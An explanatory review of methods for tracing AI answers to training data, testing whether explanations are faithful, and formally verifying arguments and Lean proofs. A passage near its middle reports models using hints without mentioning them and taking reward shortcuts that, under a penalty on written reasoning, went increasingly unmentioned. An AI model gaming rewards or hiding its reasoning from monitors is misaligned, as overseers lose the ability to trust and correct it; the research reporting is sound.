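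Berdoz and colleagues also compared the methods by taking one training step on the selected texts and measuring how much the probability of the sentence changed. For a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the single text chosen by an ordinary keyword search had the largest effect, changing the probability by 159%. The text chosen by their own method changed it by 134%, and the one chosen by TrackStar, another gradient-based method, by 4%. With literary texts, where style matters more, the top 20 texts from keyword search changed the probability by 104%, compared with 471% for theirs. Shared words therefore seem to indicate influence fairly well when an answer states a fact, but poorly when the influence is on style.

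#### Searching for similar documents

Similarity search turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the training documents whose numbers are closest to those of the answer. To measure how well this works, researchers need to know where the model learned each fact. In *DataDignity* (May 2026), Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier made this possible by generating 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist, and further training nine open models on them. They then asked the models questions about the articles and used various methods to rank the documents that might be the source of each answer.

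Recall@10 is the percentage of answers for which a correct document appears among the top ten. The best of eleven standard search methods averaged 37.3. Li and colleagues trained a ranking model that raised this to 52.2. Its training included decoys, which kept an article's topic and much of its wording but omitted or altered the facts needed for the answer.

Results depended heavily on the wording of the question. With plain questions, Recall@10 rose from 55.7 to 77.2. With indirect questions, which shared fewer words with the article, it rose only from 12.0 to 17.7. The average of 52.2 means that for nearly half of the answers, the ten documents did not include the right one.

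### Models built to show their sources

Some developers have tried to make tracing easier by changing the model itself. Guide Labs designed the language model Steerling-8B to link its output to parts of the input, to concepts that people can understand and to training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

The link to concepts is part of how the model computes its output. Just before choosing a word, the model splits its internal state into three parts and adds up their contributions to the word's score:

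score of a word = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 that the developers named and labeled in the training data. Because the score is a simple sum, each concept's contribution is exact. But this applies only to the final step and does not explain how the model's earlier layers produced those concepts.

To link a text to its training data, Steerling searches an index for similar pieces. The developers built the index by dividing the training data into about 11 billion pieces of text and storing a compressed list of numbers for each, which takes up 808 gigabytes. In a test with 1,000 pieces taken from the index, the search returned the original piece among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search is accurate, but the test did not measure whether the pieces it finds had any effect on the model's output,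 which is what an influence function estimates.

Ley and colleagues tried to build the influence of training examples into the prediction itself. Their model, PRISM, predicts each word by combining a small number of learned patterns, called prototypes, and a remainder. Training pulls each prototype towards a group of similar training examples, so a user can see which prototypes contributed to a word and which examples lie near them. Estimating influence through the prototypes is about 500 times faster than standard methods that use the same amount of memory. PRISM models with up to 1.6 billion parameters have average scores at most 2.5 percentage points below those of ordinary models of the same size, but nobody has yet shown that the approach works at the size of leading models.

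### Why a matching document need not be a cause

Thousands of web pages probably repeat the dosing rule for apixaban. A tracing tool might find one that matches the model's answer perfectly, but if the developers had left that page out of the training data, the model would almost certainly have learned the rule from the others. The same is true of every page, so the answer doesn't depend on any single one, although removing all of them might change it. DataDignity has a similar problem because its models trained on both the invented articles and paraphrases of them. The test accepts any version of the right article as correct, so a high score doesn't show which version the model learned from.

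Documents that affected the answer may not resemble it. A model that has never seen the apixaban dose for an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg could work it out from the label's rule. It could have learned how to apply "at least two of three conditions" from texts on other subjects, and a search for pages about apixaban would not find those texts.

Li and colleagues accept this limit and describe a highly ranked document as "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation". The document can still help someone check the answer, because they can read it and see whether it supports what the model said. But a publisher trying to prove that a model learned something from a particular book would need stronger evidence, such as a change in the model's answers after retraining without the book.

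## Whether an explanation gives the model's real reasons

In the apixaban example, the system gives the patient's age and weight as its reasons for recommending 2.5 mg. It could generate the same explanation if it had copied the dose from an old prescription, and there is no record of its true reasons to compare the explanation with. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, in three main ways:

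- They remove a reason that the explanation cites and ask the question again. This assumes that the answer would change without a real reason.
- They show the explanation to an observer, who predicts how the model will answer altered versions of the question. This assumes that if the predictions improve, it is because the explanation describes how the model decides.
- They compare the explanation with activity inside the model. This assumes that they can recognise a concept in the model's internal values and tell whether it affected the answer.

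The same explanation can pass one test and fail another because the tests are based on different assumptions. Sun (2026) concludes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single measure is sufficient for every task.

### Removing a cited reason

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, applied the removal test to medicine. They gave six language models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and asked each model for an answer and the clinical concepts behind it. They then deleted one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. For each question, the score is

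causal faithfulness score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer ÷ all cited concepts

One question describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and asks which further finding is most likely. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits a genetic disorder called DiGeorge syndrome. The model gave the same answer when the researchers deleted the jaw and palate from the question, so they counted this reason as unused, but they counted the heart defect as a real reason because deleting it changed the answer. Three of the five concepts the model cited counted as real reasons, for a score of 0.60.

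Removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time across all six models. The average score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for wrong ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language.

The apixaban case shows a problem with this inference. If the patient's creatinine were 1.6 mg/dL instead of 1.1, the patient would meet all three of the label's conditions for the lower dose, which requires only two. A model might check all three, recommend 2.5 mg and correctly report that it used all three. Deleting only the age, only the weight or only the creatinine would still leave two conditions that justify 2.5 mg. The explanation would therefore score 0 out of 3, even though the model used every reason it gave.

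Redundant reasons could also explain why correct answers scored lower. An exam question may contain several clues that point to the same diagnosis. The more clues there are, the more likely a model is to answer correctly, and the less likely it is to change its answer when one clue is removed. Consistent with this, scores were lowest on the questions that most models got right. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, averaged 0.035 on the easy questions and 0.382 on the 23 hardest. But shortcuts would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from these results which explanation is correct.

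#### Removing several reasons, or adding one

Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that their test can leave redundant clues in place, and they propose removing several concepts at once. For the patient with a creatinine of 1.6, deleting any two of the three facts would leave too little to justify the lower dose. But this method requires many reruns, since five cited concepts can be removed in 31 different combinations.

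Adding a reason can also reveal redundancy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a minimal system in which two internal parts copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. When the input is on, switching off one part doesn't change the output, because the other part is still on. But when the input is off, switching on one part is enough to turn on the output.

We can do the same with the dose. An 82-year-old who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1 should get 5 mg. If we raise the creatinine to 1.6 and the model switches to 2.5 mg, it uses creatinine, at least for this patient. Finding a set of changes that works for a whole language model is harder, because its redundant routes can differ from one input to another.

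#### Answers that change by themselves

The removal test can also count a reason as real when it isn't, because a model's answers vary from run to run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this variation undermines the assumptions behind many tests of faithfulness.

Random variation between runs may have affected Bolla and colleagues' results. When they repeated questions without deleting anything, OpenBioLLM-8B gave a consistent answer in only 73% of runs. Its answer would therefore differ between two identical runs at least a quarter of the time, about as often as it changed after a deletion (28%). The deletion test might have used settings that produce less variation, but the study doesn't report a control that measured how often answers changed when the question stayed the same and subtracted that rate. Answers varied most on the questions with the highest faithfulness scores,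 as one would expect if some of the changes after deletions were random.

In the newborn example, two of the three concepts that passed were "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", which are the model's diagnosis and its answer. Neither appears in the paper's summary of the facts of the case, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted.

Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only about 9% of their cited concepts. They warn that agreement between models can hide different reasoning. But runs of the same model shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts, so the low overlap between models probably reflects differences in wording more than in reasoning.

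### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result with a different test. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave on similar questions. Their test works as follows:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
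2. The researchers choose another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain.
3. An observer, which is another language model, sees the first answer and predicts what the original model will say about the second patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The original model answers the second question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

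The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, they have gained 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations raised the five observers' average accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11% to 37%.

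This test works better when reasons are redundant. Suppose the model explains that the patient meets all three conditions and that two are enough. An observer can then predict that lowering the age to 70 will not change the dose, but that also raising the weight to 70 kg will. The test could also reveal that the model copied the dose from the prescription. After reading that the dose depends on age and weight, an observer would predict 5 mg for a heavier patient, but the model would still copy 2.5 mg.

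#### How much comes from the model's own knowledge

An explanation might help an observer simply because it is sensible, even if it doesn't describe how the model decided. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family (such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3) that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models.

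Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The difference is consistent but small. Explanations from other models provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of it doesn't require special access to the model's reasons.

Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were also so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so it can't have based its first answer on that principle alone.

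Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because the models' answers vary. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of 78%, not 100%. But the measured gain was 36%, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

These results are compatible with those of Bolla and colleagues. An explanation that lists four irrelevant findings and one decisive one would do badly on the removal test but could still help an observer. The gain is also an average, so it can't show whether a particular explanation is faithful. And the questions gave the models little incentive to hide their reasons, but such incentives might matter more in other settings.

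### Checking a draft explanation claim by claim

If software can rerun a model on altered inputs, it can test an explanation before anyone reads it. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system called FAX that does this. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) A language model explains the decisions of a second model, such as a program that plays a video game, and checks its own draft against that program:

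1. It writes a draft, using standard tools such as feature attribution.
2. It splits the draft into claims. One claim might be that the program made a stone pickaxe because its priority was to gather iron.
3. It notes where each claim came from. Claims based on attribution scores or on general knowledge of the game need a test.
4. It plans up to three tests per claim, each with a result that the claim predicts. For the pickaxe, it could remove the iron from the game and see whether the program still makes one.
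5. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out or qualifies those where the result is unclear.

Kim and colleagues tried FAX on 41 questions about three game-playing programs, which they had trained with different goals, such as finding diamonds or avoiding attacks on monsters. An evaluator model used each explanation to make five predictions about how the program would respond to specific changes in the game. The researchers then made those changes and ran the program. With FAX, 46% of the predictions were right, compared with 20% for the best alternative and 17% for FAX without its verification step.

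They also had the language model reflect on the draft and revise it without running any tests. This scored 18%, so the benefit came from testing claims against the program, not from a second round of writing. However, they didn't try giving the unverified version the same number of extra queries with no restrictions on their use. The explanations were about equally fluent with and without verification, so a reader could not have picked out the better ones by their style.

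Verification increased the text the language model had to process from about 15,000 to 39,000 tokens per question. More than half of the predictions were still wrong, although some of those errors may have come from the evaluator.

Kim and colleagues also tested FAX on models that predict diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. A language model with no access to the prediction model scored 74% on these, slightly above FAX's 70%. It could apparently guess what a diabetes model would do from general knowledge about diabetes. After the researchers removed the most important feature and retrained the prediction models, FAX scored 71% and the language model did worse. The paper gives the language model's new score as 60% in one place and 68% in another. Guessing from general knowledge may also explain why explanations from other models worked nearly as well in Mayne and colleagues' study.

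Redundant reasons are also a problem for FAX, which counts a claim as refuted if removing the supposed cause leaves the decision unchanged. For the patient with a creatinine of 1.6, it could therefore delete all three true reasons from the explanation. One remedy is to test the claim that the patient gets the lower dose because at least two conditions hold. If the claim is true, changing one fact should leave the dose the same, and changing two should raise it.

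### Looking inside the model

Changing a model's input shows what affects its answer, but not how the model produced it. Some researchers therefore look for the stated reasons in the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text.

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's explanations against its activations, using questions that take two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. To work out the answer, Sweden, a model has to identify the director, Ingmar Bergman. If the model's explanation names Bergman, the researchers use a tool that turns activations into words to search for him in the activations from the run that produced the answer.

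For Gemma 2 27B, the name in the explanation also appeared in the activations for 69% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. For a smaller Mistral model, the figures were 51% and 33%. If the name is missing, the model may have made up the step afterward, or the tool may have failed to find it. The model may also not have used a name that is present, for instance if it had memorised that *Persona* is a Swedish film.

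#### Deleting concepts from the activations

To find out whether a concept affected the answer, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, did this for chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps that a model writes before its answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into thousands of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Their method has four steps:

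1. The model answers a question directly, and the researchers record which features are active at the point where it gives the answer.
2. The model answers the same question after writing out its reasoning, and they record the active features again.
3. They identify the features that are active in both runs.
4. They delete these shared features from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls:

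Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with shared features deleted)

A large fall in the probability suggests that the concepts active after the written reasoning also produce the direct answer. If the probability hardly changes, the reasoning may be a justification added afterward. Deleting all the shared features together avoids part of the redundancy problem, because none of them is left to replace another.

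Across five open models with up to 9 billion parameters, deleting the shared features had a much larger effect than deleting the same number of other active features. But the amount of overlap between the two runs poorly predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-average overlap had an above-average effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Checking only for matching concepts would therefore give little evidence of which ones the model used.

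The test does not show that the written reasons are complete. In a case study, Wang and colleagues found that some concepts with a large effect on the answer never appeared in the written reasoning. A large Δp might also come from features that have little to do with reasons. For example, a feature for "the answer is option B" would probably be active in both runs, and deleting it would make that answer less likely whatever the model had written.

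#### A test with a known cause

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied a case in which the cause of the answer was known. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, and that option was always wrong. In three small models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet when the models had to explain their choice, three of the four in the study mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

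There are two possible reasons for the omission. The process that generates the explanation may not use the expert's opinion, or it may use the opinion without mentioning it. Since the text is the same either way, Eftekharizadeh looked at the activations.

In the strongest result, a pattern in one model's activations accurately encoded which option the expert had named, and altering the pattern shifted the explanation. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure with scrambled labels, which produced a pattern with no information about what the expert had said. Altering this second pattern had 61% to 76% as much effect. Most of the original shift therefore came from disturbing the model in general, so the shift is only weak evidence that the explanation used the expert's opinion.

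Eftekharizadeh concludes that these tests did not establish whether the explanations used the expert's opinion. The fourth model passed one version of the test, but the alterations with real and scrambled labels differed in size, which could account for the result. A failed test doesn't show that the explanation ignored the opinion either, because the model may encode the opinion somewhere the researchers didn't look.

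#### Whether internal evidence helps in practice

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured how useful such tools are for predicting behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses and runs experiments to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When CHIVE renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently misled it.

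The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 predict the results of experiments like this one. None of three tools that translate activations into concepts or sentences made its predictions better than they were with the transcript alone. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

The tools usually identified both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool that describes activations in ordinary language stated a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the changes that did affect the behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such descriptions can be plausible without being faithful, and that checking them requires intervening in the model.

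For now, the most dependable way to check a stated reason is often to change the input and rerun the model several times. A full CHIVE investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments, costs about $1 to $2. Methods that examine a model's internals need access to its activations, which users of commercial models generally don't have.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, because the model generates each word from the text so far. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether the reasoning reports what drove the decision from whether the answer depends on the reasoning. A model could follow its written steps exactly without mentioning that it chose them to reach an answer the user had suggested.

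One way to test whether the answer depends on the reasoning is to delete a step and see whether the answer changes. But the answer may stay the same because the model has redundant reasons for it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a model may process several routes to an answer at once while its written reasoning describes only one. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), if there are k redundant routes, deleting a step should change the answer at most 1/k of the time. If deletions change the answer 25% of the time, the model could have up to four routes. If they never change it, the formula sets no limit on the number of routes, and the steps could be either redundant or irrelevant.

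Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning reports what drove its decision by adding a hint to the question. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported that models often used such hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. This was an early warning that developers could not rely on written reasoning to reveal everything that affected an answer.

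Mayne and colleagues note that hint tests have become less informative because newer models follow misleading hints less often. An explanation can only leave out a hint's influence if the hint affected the answer, so researchers have fewer cases to study. Explanations can still leave out other influences, including shortcuts that models learn in training.

Developers train many models by rewarding high scores on tasks, and models sometimes find shortcuts that raise the score without doing the task properly. In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions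 rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests the penalty caused the change, but the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model.

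At the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading the reasoning would have caught most of them. But the absence of a shortcut from the reasoning had become weaker evidence that the model hadn't taken one. The same could happen if developers trained a model to produce explanations that look acceptable to a verifier. The CREDIT method described earlier carries less of this risk because it trains the model to mention an influence whenever reruns show one.

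## Whether the stated reasons justify the conclusion

An explanation can report a model's real reasons and still be a bad argument. It is valid if its reasons, taken as true, justify its conclusion. For a rule like the one on the apixaban label, this can be tested exactly, by checking that every possible patient who fits the stated reasons should get the dose in the conclusion. "The patient is 82 and weighs 58 kg" passes this test, but "The patient is over 80" fails because some patients over 80 should get a different dose.

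Software can run this test without access to the model that wrote the explanation, so a pass is no evidence that the model used the stated reasons. If an explanation for a drug dose is valid but unfaithful, the dose is still as well supported as the facts behind it, but the explanation is a poor guide to what the model will recommend for the next patient. If the explanation is faithful but invalid, the dose may be right by luck, and the same mistake will probably produce a wrong dose for someone else. A valid argument can also rest on false reasons, such as an outdated patient weight.

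### Checking an argument with logic

The strictest way to check validity is to translate the argument into logic and let a program work out whether the conclusion follows. For the apixaban patient, this takes five steps:

1. **Translate the rule.** Let A mean "age is 80 or over", W "weight is 60 kg or less" and C "creatinine is 1.5 mg/dL or more". The dose is 2.5 mg if (A and W) or (A and C) or (W and C), and 5 mg otherwise.
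2. **Translate the reasons.** The age is 82 and the weight is 58, so A and W are true. The explanation does not mention creatinine, so C stays open.
3. **Translate the conclusion.** The dose is 2.5 mg.
4. **Look for a counterexample.** A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, takes the rule and the reasons and adds the opposite of the conclusion, "the dose is not 2.5 mg". Here no values fit, because A and W together force the lower dose. The conclusion therefore follows.
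5. **Return what failed.** If the explanation had given only the age, the solver would have found a counterexample, such as a patient of 82 who weighs 75 kg, has a creatinine of 1.1 and should get 5 mg. The model can use this to add the missing reason or correct the dose.

A theorem prover tries to prove the conclusion from the premises. If it gets stuck, the step where it stopped shows what is missing.

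The solver checks the answer only against the rule it is given. Suppose the model translates "at least two of three conditions" as "any one of three" (A or W or C). For an 82-year-old who weighs 75 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1, only A is true, but the solver still confirms a dose of 2.5 mg. That dose follows correctly from the translated rule, but it is half the 5 mg the patient needs.

A pharmacist could catch this error by checking all eight true-or-false combinations of the three conditions. The correct rule lowers the dose in four of them and the mistranslated rule in seven, and the two rules differ whenever exactly one condition holds. But a policy with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, too many for most people to review.

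This kind of checking suits arguments that apply a rule, such as a dosing limit or a refund policy. Much clinical reasoning relies on evidence that makes a diagnosis more likely without implying it. Given only fever and a cough, for example, a solver would report that pneumonia does not follow, even if it is a sensible diagnosis.

### Proving explanations in Isabelle

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) applied the method to ordinary English in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, using Isabelle, a long-established theorem prover. Each test item has a premise, a conclusion and an explanation that should connect them. In one, the premise is that a man and a woman sit on a park bench, the conclusion is that there are people outside, and the explanation is that a man and a woman are at the park.

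A language model translates the sentences into logic, and further checks look for translation errors. One check is an attempt to prove "False" from the translated sentences. If it succeeds, the sentences contradict each other, and contradictory premises can prove anything. Isabelle then calls several automatic provers. If they find no proof, the language model drafts a step-by-step proof. If a step fails, it goes back to the model, which rewrites the explanation and tries again, up to ten times.

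The park explanation fails at first because it is missing premises. A reader knows that men and women are people and that parks are outdoors, but a prover can use these facts only if they are stated.

Quan and colleagues tested four language models on 100 items from each of three datasets. DeepSeek-V3 did best:

| Dataset | Valid at first | Valid after rewriting | Earlier system, after rewriting |
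|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (everyday scenes) | 41% | 95% | 69% |
| QASC (science questions that combine facts) | 17% | 90% | 38% |
| WorldTree (science questions with longer chains of facts) | 7% | 73% | 31% |

Many of the explanations may have left out only what any reader would fill in, so the low initial figures do not mean that most were bad. GPT-4o's final success rate on WorldTree fell from 56% to 17% when the feedback included only whether a proof existed, and not which step had failed.

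The success rates are also weak evidence that the translations were right. One of the checks compares words such as "all" and "some" in the logic with general knowledge, to avoid premises like "all animals are mammals". Without this check, DeepSeek-V3's final success rates hardly changed, at 96%, 93% and 70%. But human reviewers found that such errors rose from 10% to 16% on e-SNLI, from 25% to 35% on QASC and from 31% to 38% on WorldTree. Isabelle cannot detect these errors because it checks only whether a conclusion follows from the premises, not whether the premises are true.

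Quan and colleagues also turned the logic back into English and measured how similar the result was to the original sentence. This check would probably miss the error in the apixaban rule, since "at least two of three" and "any one of three" differ by only a few words.

A user also learns less about the model from a rewritten explanation. It can take up to ten attempts to produce a version that a prover accepts, and that version may contain reasons that played no part in the model's original answer.

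### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a checker of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, and charges by the amount of text it processes. A company uploads a policy, such as its rules on refunds, and the service tests a chatbot's answers against it. An, Bayless and colleagues, all but one of whom work for AWS, describe how the service works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* and report that its soundness exceeds 99%.

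A language model first translates the policy into rules, which people can review and correct. Three language models then separately translate each answer into premises and a conclusion. By default, the system gives a verdict only if all three translations mean the same thing. A solver then checks whether the conclusion follows from the policy, contradicts it, or does neither.

In one example, a chatbot wrongly tells a senior that $35.40 is not enough to visit a park in the low season. The senior discount brings the price with tax to $35.75, but the solver found that a visitor who accepts a smaller discount in exchange for using cheap credits pays only $35.34. Two Claude models from 2025 had accepted the chatbot's answer.

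#### What 99% soundness means

In logic, a sound argument is a valid one with true premises. An and colleagues use the word for a rate:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

They tested 563 answers about policy documents three times each, for 1,689 verdicts. The system approved 10 wrong answers, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. Other measures from the same test look very different:

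| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the system did not approve (sensitivity) | 548 of 558 (98.2%) |
| Right answers that it approved (specificity) | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) |
| Approvals that were right | 169 of 179 (94.4%) |
| Right verdicts overall | 717 of 1,689 (42.4%) |

The system failed to confirm 962 of 1,131 correct answers, or 85%. A system that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, so An and colleagues also report the share of correct answers approved. They chose soundness because their customers want to know how often any given request will lead to a wrong approval. But a user who sees an approval needs to know how often approvals are wrong, and in this test about one in 18 was. A third of the test answers were wrong. If only a tenth had been, the same error rates would have made about one approval in 76 wrong.

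AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the product without explaining how the company had measured that accuracy. Only 42% of verdicts were right in the later test, although a buyer might take the title to mean that 99% would be.

Much of the system's caution comes from requiring three translations to agree. With a single translation, soundness was 98.4% and the system approved 28% of right answers. Three language-model judges that had to be unanimous, with no solver, reached 98.2% soundness and approved 32% of right answers. On this test, translating an answer once and passing it to a solver worked about as well as asking three judges.

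An and colleagues argue that an unapproved answer is not a failure, because the chatbot can revise it or pass the customer to a person. But nearly nine in ten answers in the test went unapproved, so someone would have many to review. Three rounds of revision did raise the share of approved answers from 9% to 46% on policies from six businesses, although the same system judged the revised answers.

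Human review of the translated policy also helps. For Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of work raised the number of right answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and cut the number of wrong answers approved from two to zero. The test included only 18 wrong answers, so the true rate of approving wrong answers could still be well above 1%.

Many of the policy errors came from exceptions elsewhere in the document. Ryanair's policy first states that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and only later lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to let board. The apixaban label has the same structure, with its advice on ketoconazole coming later.

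### Why mathematics is the strongest case

Mathematics leaves less room for such errors. Its terms have exact definitions, its arguments start from a short list of axioms, and a conclusion either follows or does not. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write formal proofs by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

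Nobody needs to read those lines to trust them, because the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a proof spells out every inference. A small program called the kernel checks each inference against Lean's rules. In their lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". If the kernel works, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an unreliable AI model wrote the proof.

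Lean's kernel has had bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual definition. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report.

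Lean now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming set theory is consistent. A false proof would now have to get past several independent programs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions.

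#### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

We still need to check what the proof proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It fails because 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

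That mistake would soon become apparent, because no proof of a false statement would pass the kernel. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Karazoupis used this to replace "the sum equals the target" with a weaker condition that 3 + 3 satisfies for every even target from 6 upward. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true, but it is not Goldbach's conjecture.

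A person can guard against such substitutions by writing the intended statement in a separate file and running a tool called Comparator. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, Comparator guarantees that the proof establishes that statement, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends Comparator for proofs that may be malicious, but warns that a person still has to get the statement right.

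#### The matrix multiplication exponent

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. The exponent, ω, is the smallest number for which about n^ω operations are enough to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers, up to an arbitrarily small margin in the exponent. The textbook method takes about n³ operations. For n = 10,000, that is a trillion, while n^(9/4) is a billion, ignoring constant factors.

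Maier (2026) traces the history of faster matrix multiplication in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that n^2.81 operations are enough to multiply two n × n matrices, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the answer to be 2. In October, OpenAI published a method that reaches 9/4. Other researchers have since re-proved that result, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) is one outside account of it. A paper from November proves that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4.

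That paper is 111 pages long, and the Lean proof has over 250,000 lines. But the statement that Comparator checks is short. As Maier describes it:

- A program may use constants, inputs, addition, subtraction and multiplication, and each operation costs one unit.
- Each output must equal the matching entry of the product as an exact identity, so the program has to work for all matrices.
- The exponent is the lower limit of the growth rates that such programs can achieve.
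- This exponent equals 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide as usual.

A specialist can compare this with the standard definition of ω without following the proof. Unlike the Lean proof, the paper's main theorem also allows division and gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for each matrix size. Omitting division matters little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing it doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields.

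Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, dismisses objections based on minor discrepancies between formal and informal proofs as trivial in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post written the day after the release. That seems right for the value of ω, but someone who wanted to rely on the bound for a particular n would still need to check the paper.

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the kernel check. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that Go Check Yourself, a small auditing site, did so on 5 December. The site rebuilt the proof from its source code, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted it. The proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.
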